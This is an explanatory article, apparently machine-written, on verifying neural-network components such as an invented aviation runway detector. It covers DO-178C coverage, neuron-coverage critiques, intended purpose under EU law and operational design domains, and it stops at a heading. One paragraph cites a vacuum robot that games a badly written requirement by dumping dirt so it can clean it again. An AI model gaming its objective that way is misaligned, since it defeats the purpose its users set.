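# Verifying AI components for a specified intended use, and how neural networks differ from classical software

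## What it means to verify a component for an intended use

Verifying an AI component means gathering evidence that it meets its requirements under the conditions it was designed for. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long had to show this for each part of a product before anyone relies on it, and they have established methods for hand-written software. Many of the parts they now want to use are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe this as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development and judge the existing aviation standards insufficient for it.

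### The component and the system around it

A component is a part of a larger system, and it has defined inputs and outputs. In this field, it is usually a trained network and the code that runs it. The system is everything, including people, that has to work together for the user to get a result.

Suppose a company builds a runway detector. A camera in the nose of an aircraft films the ground ahead during a landing approach, and a neural network outlines the runway in each image. The company supplies the detector only for use in daylight, from 3 km to 300 m before landing. This detector is invented, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes a real counterpart among the use cases in its guidance on machine learning, a visual landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean.

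Here the component is the network and its code. The system also includes the camera, its mounting, the software that turns an outline into guidance, the cockpit display and the pilot. If the camera is crooked, the system gives bad guidance even when the detector is flawless. A detector that misses the runway in a single image may do no harm if the software that uses its output ignores brief gaps. So we can't determine how good the detector has to be without considering the rest of the system.

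Systems engineers mostly treat verifying an AI component as a familiar task. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* keeps the high-level definitions unchanged and has engineers check the AI subsystem and its interfaces as they would any other. However, the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that the parts of many AI systems interact in complex networks rather than in layers that an evaluator could check one at a time. It adds that a component that does well in one evaluation may do worse when people use it differently. These concerns probably apply more to a general-purpose language model than to a detector that takes in one image and outputs one outline, because the detector, unlike the language model, separates cleanly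 from its surroundings.

### Where a network's behaviour comes from

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. An image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, such a layer turns its input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights. The next layer does the same to the result, and so on until the last layer gives the output, in this case the position of the runway's edges.

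Engineers start with random weights and a collection of examples, each an image on which a person has marked the correct outline. They run the network on some of these and compute one number, the loss, which is larger the further the network's outlines lie from the marked ones. Calculus then gives the direction in which to nudge every weight so that the loss falls slightly:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

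A computer repeats this many thousands of times. After that the engineers usually freeze the weights and install them.

The code that does the multiplying is short, and it could be much the same in a network that looks for tumours in X-rays. The weights are mostly what make this network a runway detector. There may be millions of them, and because no programmer chose their values, the network can pick up a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. Relying on snow lowered the loss on the training images, so training put that rule into the weights. A runway detector could similarly come to depend on a style of painted marking that is common at the airports in its training set.

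According to the committee, the data specify how a learned component should function, but this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input.

### Building the system right and building the right system

In verification, engineers ask "Am I building the product right?", and in validation, they ask "Am I building the right product?" A UC Irvine lecture phrases the questions this way and also gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 definitions, which are narrower. Boehm described validation as evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with its requirements, which many engineers would now count as verification.

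In current usage, verification and validation measure a product against different standards. NASA engineers run verification tests against the approved requirements, in a controlled environment where they can trace the cause of a failure. They run validation tests against the concept of operations, a description of how people will use the product, under realistic or simulated conditions with typical users in mind. SEBoK's *System Verification*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, requires "objective evidence" for verification, so a developer's belief that the product is fine does not count.

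For the runway detector, verification means checking that its outlines are as accurate as required, in daylight and within the specified distances. Validation means checking whether outlines that accurate, over those distances, are what a crew needs to land. If the guidance software needs outlines down to 100 m and the specified distances don't extend that far, the detector can pass every verification test and still be unsuitable for its intended use.

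In the definitions that NIST takes from the quality standard ISO 9000, the term "intended use" appears under validation, while verification is only a check against the input requirements. Verifying a component for an intended use therefore means first turning the use into requirements and then checking the component against them. Validation covers the first step. If the requirements leave out part of the use, verification will not check that part.

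Different people often hold the knowledge needed for each step. NIST observes that a model's developer understands it deeply but may not know what resellers and end users will do with it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. This is a practical reason to write down the intended use.

People who train neural networks use "validation" in another sense. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings and learning process, and "testing data" as data for an independent check of expected performance before release. A good score on validation data therefore doesn't show that anyone has validated the product.

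*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, lists verification, validity, security and control as separate research aims. Verification and validity follow the established distinction between building the system right and building the right system. Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

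They also gave the general form of a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A component for which such a theorem has been proved can still behave badly. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when a crew switches on the daylight detector at night, or the requirements ψ may be wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement, from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof would catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal statement of what is desirable to check ψ against.

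### What "the component works" leaves out

Once φ and ψ are in view, "the detector works" is plainly an unfinished sentence. A complete one has four slots:

> The component does [task] under [conditions] with at least [required performance], and the evidence supports this with [confidence].

The task has to be defined narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether the component had done it. "Finds the runway" could mean reporting that a runway is in view or tracing its edges, and a network might be excellent at one and poor at the other. The invented detector's task is to outline the runway in each image.

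The conditions, which correspond to φ, are daylight and a distance of 3 km to 300 m before landing. Engineers would specify them in far more detail as the operational design domain (ODD). Changing the conditions changes the claim, even if every weight stays the same. A detector can work in daylight and fail at night, and evidence of how it performs in one condition doesn't show how it performs in the other.

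The required performance is a number or limit that specifies how close the outline must be to the true edges, and how often. Together with the task, it makes up ψ. Without it, we can't judge whether a detector that is right on 99 per cent of images is good enough, because that depends on what the rest of the system can tolerate.

Confidence is the part of a verification claim that people most easily forget. Twenty correct outlines out of twenty and two thousand out of two thousand both score 100 per cent, but the larger test is much stronger evidence. A detector that fails on one image in ten would still get through twenty independently chosen images without an error about 12 per cent of the time, but would almost never get through two thousand. Learning theorists state the error rate and confidence together by saying that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the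 error rate is at most ε. Russell and colleagues cautioned that the guarantees then available in this form mostly covered rather unrealistic settings, and even there required prohibitively large samples. Whatever the method, a verification claim still needs to state its confidence. NIST expects many findings about AI systems to be probabilistic, and wants the people who receive them to understand that they are not certain.

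The slots can also be used to judge evidence that others have produced. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, ask that verification cover "all the requirements and operating conditions associated with the intended use" and that its results be meaningful in the setting where the component will work. For a self-driving car, they regard robustness to changes in image contrast as less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather. Similarly, a runway detector's developers may find it easy to darken test images by a fixed percentage, but tests with haze or a low sun would better match the conditions pilots meet.

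### Intended use in law

Legislators also tie the assessment of a product to a stated use. The EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider means the system to have, and this covers the particular setting and conditions as well as the task. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, sets this purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A brochure that promises night landings would therefore count towards the intended purpose, even if the manual limits the system to daylight.

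Several other definitions in the Act depend on this one. Performance is "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", so a system with no stated purpose has, in the Act's terms, no performance to measure. An unplanned change after release can be a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a provider could have foreseen a use outside the intended purpose, the Act calls that use "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A crew leaving the detector running into dusk would be an example.

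Since July 2026, the stated purpose has mattered even more. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. An explanatory recital leaves the provider to determine that purpose and excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. The definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, regardless of how the provider describes it, which limits what providers can gain by understating a product's safety role.

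Medical device law has used the idea for longer. In the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the intended purpose again comes from what the manufacturer supplies in the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, defines intended use more broadly as "the objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". Officials may infer that intent from the article's design or the circumstances of its distribution, as well as from the maker's claims. But a firm's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for something else does not by itself make that other use an intended one.

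A component's actual use can diverge from its documented use, and a test plan based only on the documentation will miss this. In aviation, EASA looks for evidence that a system using AI performs its intended task safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", which again names a task and conditions. None of these definitions gives a figure for required performance or for confidence. The performance figure has to come from the requirements, and the confidence from the evidence, which can be of three kinds: sampling, proof and exhaustive checking.

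## Which steps of classical software verification fail for neural networks

Aircraft makers already gather such evidence for hand-written software by following DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee and accepted by both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers who use it turn a need into code in small steps and check every step. Several of these checks require a written description of how the software should behave internally, and nobody has written one for a neural network.

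### The classical chain

The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers assess the safety of the whole system and then give the software a level from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC (explained below), plus the coverage for B and C |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision comes out both ways, plus the coverage for C |
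| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) counts 43 verification objectives in the standard, of which only a small subset applies at Level D.

Suppose the maker of the runway detector writes a little ordinary code that decides whether to show guidance to the pilot. The detector occasionally misses the runway in one image, so this code has to tolerate a gap of one image.

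Engineers begin with a high-level requirement that describes the software's external behavior, such as showing guidance during a landing approach unless the detector has lost the runway for more than one image. They then derive a low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. In this example, the low-level requirement is that guidance appears when landing mode is on (A) and the detector found the runway in either the current image (B) or the previous one (C). The programmer then writes a line of code containing the decision "A and (B or C)".

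The engineers record the links between these items in both directions. This traceability lets a reviewer start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or start from any requirement and find its code and tests. A line with no requirement behind it may do something nobody asked for. Reviewers also check each item against the one above it for accuracy and consistency.

Testers write tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and measure structural coverage while the tests run. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may contain unintended functions. So coverage mainly checks the tests and the requirements.

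Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is the strictest of the three measures. The decision here is the whole expression, and A, B and C are its conditions. The tests must make the decision come out both true and false and do the same for each condition. They must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay fixed. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

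| Test | A: landing mode on | B: runway in this image | C: runway in previous image | Show guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair, so the tests show that each condition affects the outcome on its own. For n separate conditions, testers need at least n + 1 tests, and that many is usually enough. For 20 conditions, they need about 21 tests, compared with more than a million to try every combination.

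### The same chain for the detector

High-level requirements cause the least trouble. Engineers can still write in plain text how accurate the detector must be and at what distances. But such a requirement rarely determines the correct output for a particular image. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, uses the term "actionable specification" for requirements that engineers can refine into a precise relation between input and output. He asks what would count as one for a hummingbird when the developers have only many gigabytes of bird pictures. Developers of a runway detector face the same problem.

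Traceability breaks at the low-level requirements. Suppose one of the detector's weights is 0.0371. A reviewer who asks why it isn't 0.05 will learn only that training ended on that value. The weight contributes a little to the outlines in many images, and no requirement explains it.

Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating the weights as a parameter file, but judged the required verification impossible for a large network. DO-178C lets developers keep configuration tables and databases, which a list of weights resembles, separate from the code. The developers must then verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce in the running program, which they can do for a small table of settings.

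They instead declared the trained network itself to be the low-level requirement. Developers of control software already do something similar when they design a model in a graphical tool and generate code from it. With the network as the requirement, every multiplication in the code traces to a multiplication in the network, though I think this is just bookkeeping.

 The gap has moved up one step, and nobody can trace the weights to the high-level requirements.

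Reviewers can read the code that runs the network, but they can't tell from its weights whether the detector finds runways in haze. They can also inspect the training images and labels, since those determine the weights. This catches bad data but doesn't show them what the network learned.

Engineers can run requirements-based tests on the detector much as before, but each test supports a narrower conclusion. A tester who has read the guidance code knows that it never uses the aircraft's altitude, so one test at 500 m stands for tests at every altitude. Testers call such interchangeable inputs an equivalence class. The detector's code contains no branch that would show which images belong together. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports a steering network for self-driving cars that correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version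 of the same picture.

Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. The code performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed all of the code. MC/DC does not help either. Each neuron in a layer computes a sum and applies a fixed function to it. With the usual function, ReLU, the only decision is whether the sum is above zero. That decision has one condition, which normally comes out both ways many times while the detector processes its first image.

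Repairing a neural network also differs from repairing classical software. When the guidance code fails a test, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and repeats the tests that the line could affect. If the detector misses a runway in haze, there may be no faulty line to correct, so engineers add hazy images or correct some labels and train again. Retraining can shift every weight, and the new detector may be better in haze but worse in low sun, so the old test results no longer apply.

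### Counting on/off patterns

The units of a ReLU network might substitute for the branches of a program. For any given input, each unit is either on, passing a positive sum forward, or off, passing zero. The network computes one fixed linear formula for all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern, so a pattern corresponds fairly well to a path through an ordinary program. A network of 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

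Many of these patterns can never occur. If all 300 units are in one layer and receive five input numbers, at most about 20 billion patterns are possible, because 300 flat boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into only that many regions. The limit rises steeply with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands, so testers can't visit all the patterns of a realistic vision network.

Testers could settle for seeing every unit on at least once and off at least once. If all 300 units can reach both states, this takes at most 301 inputs. The first input puts each unit in one state, and each unit then needs at most one more input to reach the other. Often a few inputs are enough. For example, in a single layer whose units have no constant term, each unit computes max(0, w·x). For any input x, the sum for −x is w·(−x) = −(w·x), so x and −x together turn every unit both on and off, unless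 a sum is exactly zero. These two inputs then achieve full coverage but test only two of the layer's on/off patterns.

The tests would reach the same coverage on an untrained network with random weights. The coverage score is calculated without using the right answer, so it doesn't show that the output is correct. MC/DC also needs about n + 1 tests for n conditions, but each condition has a meaning that comes from a requirement, so a tester knows what should happen when it changes. The network's units have no such meaning, so a tester doesn't know how the runway outline should change when unit 217 switches off.

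### Neuron coverage and its critics

Researchers still hoped that activity inside a network would reveal where its tests were thin. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (units with output above t on some test) ÷ (all units)

The neuron coverage score depends heavily on the threshold t. In a six-unit example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage falls from 67 per cent to 17 per cent when t rises from 0 to 0.75.

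A random input that executed all of the code typically reached less than 10 per cent neuron coverage, so further tests could still raise this measure. The DeepXplore tool adjusts an existing input to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of errors.

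The tool searched for disagreement directly, so its success did not show how much the coverage goal had contributed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short 2019 conference paper, argued that the faults reported in such work probably came from the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe supporting evidence from an earlier comparison by Yan and colleagues, in which a coverage-driven method uncovered defects less effectively than one that simply followed the network's gradients.

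Harel-Canada and colleagues tested most directly whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more errors. They modified two standard methods of making adversarial inputs to also raise coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding errors in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. These are correlations, and only for adversarial errors. The researchers warned against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but did not conclude that the measure is useless.

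Researchers have kept proposing new coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, includes some that count clusters of outputs within a layer and others that follow chains of influence from unit to unit. NLC, a prominent measure from 2023, uses the variances and covariances of the outputs in each layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a unit the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test suite gets a worse score. NLC's designers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the tests, the score varied by up to 10.42 per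 cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues examined several coverage measures on language models. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either altered copies that it still handled correctly or altered copies that made it fail. The failing copies raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than the harmless ones. For the language model BERT, neuron coverage at the lowest threshold was already 100 per cent on the correct inputs, so adding failing inputs could not raise it. The measures were better at reflecting how varied a test set was, and did so in 26 of 33 configurations. A tester in 2026 could therefore reasonably use one to notice that the test images are too much alike, but the evidence doesn't support using one the way DO-178C uses structural coverage.

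### What still works

Much of a neural component is ordinary software, and classical verification methods find bugs in it. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, ran a commercial static analysis tool, which examines source code without executing it, on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. They found memory leaks and many places where the program released memory without checking that this was valid. These unchecked releases could cause the network to load incorrect but plausible weights. They also found that two parts of a webcam demonstration could access the same image buffer at once, so the network might classify a corrupted picture. Such bugs matter at least as much in a neural component as elsewhere, because their effect on the output is hard to predict.

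Hardware engineers can still use their own standard, DO-254, and a network that runs on a standard processor needs no special hardware treatment. Engineers must still check that the installed network behaves like the trained one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that training is done on powerful computers with tools that may not suit an aircraft, and that moving the network to a small onboard computer can introduce subtle discrepancies. Engineers can feed the same image to both versions and compare the outputs. Because the trained network provides an exact reference, this check can be as strict as any in classical verification.

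The programs that collect, resize and label the images are also hand-written. If a labelling script swaps two coordinates, the detector will learn to outline the wrong place, and a test set labelled by the same script won't reveal the error. Engineers can write requirements for such a script, review it and test it in the classical way. They seem to do this less than they should. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification approaches address data processing.

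### Two low-criticality cases

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested their approach on a network that finds airport signs in images from a taxiing aircraft. The required design assurance level depends on the intended use, even when the network is the same. If the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, Level D is enough. If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, they would assign Level C, and if it steers an aircraft without a pilot, Level B or A.

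For the Level D version, they wrote requirements in plain text, including an average detection precision above 95 per cent. They treated the training set as part of the requirements and had people review both. They also sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, which made it easy to see whether each requirement had a test. Their main data set was 500 images from a flight simulator. When the network failed tests, the usual causes were too few training images of some condition and inaccurate labels, so they corrected the data and retrained it. The final network scored above 99 per cent on a mix of simulated images and about 50 real ones.

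Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a developer can meet all the Level D objectives. The result is limited evidence about real airports, and they presented the real-image test as a demonstration of the concept. A network that missed 5 per cent of signs would still get through 50 independent real signs without an error about 8 per cent of the time. More importantly, Level D omits the steps that fail for neural networks: low-level requirements, tracing code to them, and structural coverage. For Level C and above, they could only list possible substitutes that they were still evaluating, such as neuron coverage.

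Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to the pilot, uses a compact Level D neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results to the FAA, which then agreed on a method of compliance for this project. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, its developers can presumably compute the right answer for any test input, which makes their task much easier than that of the runway detector's developers.

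In 2025, a joint European and American committee was planning a first standard for Levels C and D, with a W-shaped process that adds a learning stage to the classical one. It had not agreed on guidance for the higher levels, A and B, which remain difficult.

### How much of the difference is one of degree

A software engineer could object that this comparison makes classical verification look more thorough than it is, since nobody tests ordinary programs on every input either. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a program with 300 independent if-statements in a row has 2^300 paths, as many as the network has patterns. Kim and colleagues note that full coverage is impractical in conventional software too, and Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether code coverage correlates with finding defects.

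Full MC/DC can miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer forgot the brackets and wrote "A and B or C", which most programming languages treat as "(A and B) or C". Guidance would then appear outside landing mode whenever the previous image contained a runway. All four tests in the table above still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line. Changing test 2 to A false, B false and C true would expose the mistake, but either set satisfies MC/DC.

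The objection also holds for requirements. A hand-written program that detected runways by their edges and colours would have no exact specification either. Goodloe argues that where actionable specifications exist, as for aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can adapt established methods to networks. Requirements are vague mostly because of the task, and people tend to use networks for tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

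The objection is weaker for traceability and repair. A reviewer who suspects a missing bracket can check by reading the line, which makes up for many tests that nobody ran. For the runway detector, an engineer has no equivalent except tools that prove limited mathematical properties of a network. An old program of several million lines may also be nearly unreadable, and a person could work through a network of a dozen units by hand. But developers of critical classical software can choose to keep it readable, with the help of coding rules such as a ban on recursion. Developers of a runway detector can't do this at present, because a network small enough to read would not find runways reliably.

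## Writing down the operating domain and the requirements

Nobody can check the runway detector by reading it, so engineers have to run it on images and check its output. They first need to decide which images it must handle and which outlines are correct. The intended use is daylight approaches from 3 km to 300 m before landing. This doesn't specify whether haze, wet runways and steep approaches are included, or how accurate the outlines must be.

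### From the system's domain to the component's

Aviation engineers first define the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system has to work. They derive it from the system's concept of operations, which should also cover situations in which the system isn't performing as it should. They then decide which part of the OD each component must handle. For the component that contains the network, the result is the operational design domain (ODD). EASA asks for both because a description that suits system designers is too coarse for the people who choose training and test images. It also wants developers to trace each ODD parameter to an OD parameter where one exists, which provides a little of the traceability that the network's weights lack.

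The two domains need not match. The landing system might also operate at night, with the crew relying on radio guidance, while the detector's ODD ends at dusk. Another part of the system then has to detect dusk and stop using the detector. An ODD can also be wider than the OD. For example, developers might train the detector on steeper approaches than the system allows, to give it some margin.

Sometimes a network's operating domain has to be narrowed because there is too little training data. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) consider a hypothetical take-off component that must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Too few take-offs have been recorded below sea level to train a network, so they restrict the network to sea level and above and have the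 rest of the component handle lower airfields.

The term ODD comes from the car industry, where it describes the whole automated driving system. A car maker's ODD is therefore closer to what European aviation guidance calls an OD. A supplier to both industries should state which one a document describes.

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through these steps for a real runway detector. They began with the aircraft's permitted positions and attitudes, then required that the runway have standard markings, be fully visible, and be the only one the aircraft could be approaching. For the detector, their first ODD was every image a camera could capture during a landing, on a very large set of runways. They called this unexploitable, because nobody can build or check a data set against it, and began describing the images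 in more detail. They later limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which generated most of their images, couldn't produce bad weather or realistic nights. This limit was unrelated to what pilots need, and they added it to the system's domain so that the designers of the landing system would know about it. They have since added a flight simulator that can produce weather.

### A domain table for the runway detector

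An ODD for the invented detector could start with five parameters. The range of approach angles comes from Cappi and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Expected mix of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 300 m to 3 km | 9, each 300 m | Even |
| Approach angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 4, each 0.4° | 90% between 2.6° and 3.4° |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | 3: up to 8 km, 8–15 km, over 15 km | 5%, 15%, 80% |
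| Light (sun's height above the horizon) | Above 0° | 3: up to 10°, 10–30°, over 30° | 4%, 46%, 50% |
| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete, dry or wet, no snow or ice | 4 | 80% dry, 20% wet |

"Daylight" is now defined by the sun's angle, which anyone can look up from the date, time and place. The bins divide each range into smaller intervals so that the tests in each can be counted.

Separate ranges for each parameter in the ODD can't exclude a combination of conditions while allowing each one on its own. For example, a low sun reflecting off a wet runway may dazzle the camera, so the engineers might add a rule that excludes a wet surface when the sun is below 10°. EASA expects such dependencies, where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another. Somebody has to keep the aircraft out of the combinations that engineers forbid, unlike those that are physically impossible,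 such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky.

The expected mix matters because an average score depends on it, and the mix varies by customer. Cappi and colleagues mention that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather distributions. A detector sold for both airports could keep the same ranges but would need a separate last column for each.

Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into three groups: the environment, the operation of the aircraft and the health of the system. The table has no parameters in the last group, so it doesn't specify whether the detector must cope with a dirty lens or a slightly misaligned camera. A reviewer who knows the aircraft would probably notice the gap quickly. EASA wants experts in both the system and the component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

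Engineers can also derive some of the most useful tests from the limits. An edge case has one parameter at its limit, such as an otherwise ordinary approach at 3.8°, and a corner case has several at their limits at once. Cappi and colleagues describe the aircraft's position and attitude with six parameters (distance, two path angles, yaw, pitch and roll), which gives 2^6 = 64 corner cases. Engineers can discard any that no aircraft could fly and test all the rest.

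### Counting and covering the combinations

The space between the corners is much harder to cover. If parameter i has bᵢ bins, the number of combinations is

N = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

The table gives 9 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 combinations. The rule about low sun and wet runways removes a sixth of them, leaving 1,080. But the table contains only two of the six position and attitude parameters. Adding the other four, with four bins each, would multiply the total before exclusions by 256, to 331,776, and the table would still have no row for cloud, terrain or camera faults.

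EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD to the necessary level of completeness, but doesn't specify how a developer should demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a procedure for doing so in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). Engineers first group related parameters, for example by merging the type and intensity of precipitation into one, and check that this hides no difference that matters for safety. They then look for dependencies between the remaining parameters and use them to remove combinations that can't occur or can't cause harm. Next they divide what is left into bins, making them finer where the parameter matters more. Finally, they list the bins that no test has reached and write new tests for them.

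The DLR researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Its inputs are the altitude difference (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds left until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). That makes 55,296,000 combinations. With so few parameters, they skipped the grouping step and instead held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignored the previous advice, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

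They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not get dangerously close in time. Only one aircraft changes altitude in their scenarios, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and they count a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a conflict. The largest gap that still matters is therefore

gap = 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × time left

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet. With ten seconds left, it is about 633 feet, so a combination of ten seconds and 1,000 feet drops out. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together the two rules cut the 192,000 combinations to 76,416, a reduction of 60.2 per cent.

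The rule about time follows from simple physics, and an assessor can check it with simple arithmetic. The other cuts need more scrutiny. Dropping two inputs removed 99.7 per cent of the original combinations, far more than the two rules did, and testing with only one of the nine possible pieces of previous advice doesn't show how the system responds after the other eight. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart assumes that they will keep moving apart. If the system wrongly told a pilot to reverse, it could make a harmless encounter dangerous, and none of the required tests would cover this case.

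Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which reached only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Low coverage was to be expected, since nobody had designed those simulations for it, but the result shows that a large data set can still miss most combinations. Even full coverage would establish little, because a combination counts as covered once it has a single data point, whether or not the output was correct. How many points each combination needs is a question of sampling. The procedure also requires parameters with a natural order, so the runway detector would need a separate treatment of surface type, such as asphalt or concrete.

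### Conditions in the world or properties of the image

The table requires visibility of at least 5 km, but the network's input is pixels, with no measure of visibility. Engineers disagree about whether an ODD should specify conditions in the world, such as fog and dusk, or properties of the input data, such as contrast and blur. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes published work of both kinds and some that tries to connect them.

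The main argument for world conditions is that people outside the development team can use them. A pilot can read a visibility report before the approach but does not know whether the image contrast will exceed 0.2. The intended use and the safety analysis of the aircraft are already stated in terms of weather and distance, so a reviewer can compare them with the ODD directly. Engineers can also write simple rules about these quantities and verify the rules by classical methods.

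However, these conditions don't fully determine the image the network receives. The same fog looks different with the sun behind it, and a lens can be out of focus on a clear day. Dario and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding blur, noise, artificial fog and changes of brightness to test images from the data set that Cappi and colleagues had used. The recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stayed the same, so a check based on those records could not detect the changes. The records also contained no weather data, so the researchers could compare the training images only with the permitted range of positions and attitudes. Just 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64 per cent, fell within that range.

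Brightness, contrast and blur avoid these problems, since a computer can measure them on every image. They also cover faults in the camera. But they don't describe what the image shows. A picture of a motorway at noon can have ideal contrast even though it contains no runway. A pale concrete runway surrounded by snow and a dark runway behind fog might have the same low contrast, although a person could easily find the first and couldn't find the second. A list of image properties can therefore look precise without establishing whether the detector suits its intended use.

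A sensible ODD probably needs to state both the world conditions the developer promises users the system will handle and the image properties engineers derive from them. EASA's guidance allows this, because it lets developers add sensor parameters such as blur from vibration. The derivation is the weak point, and Cappi and colleagues want a stated reason for each step, such as the one from mist to a range of contrast. They could justify the step for geometry, because standard camera equations give the runway's place in the image from the aircraft's position. For weather, they only sketched the derivation and limited the domain to clear days. A developer who wants to include haze would have to measure how it changes the image, for instance by filming runways in known visibility.

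### Deriving a domain from recorded data

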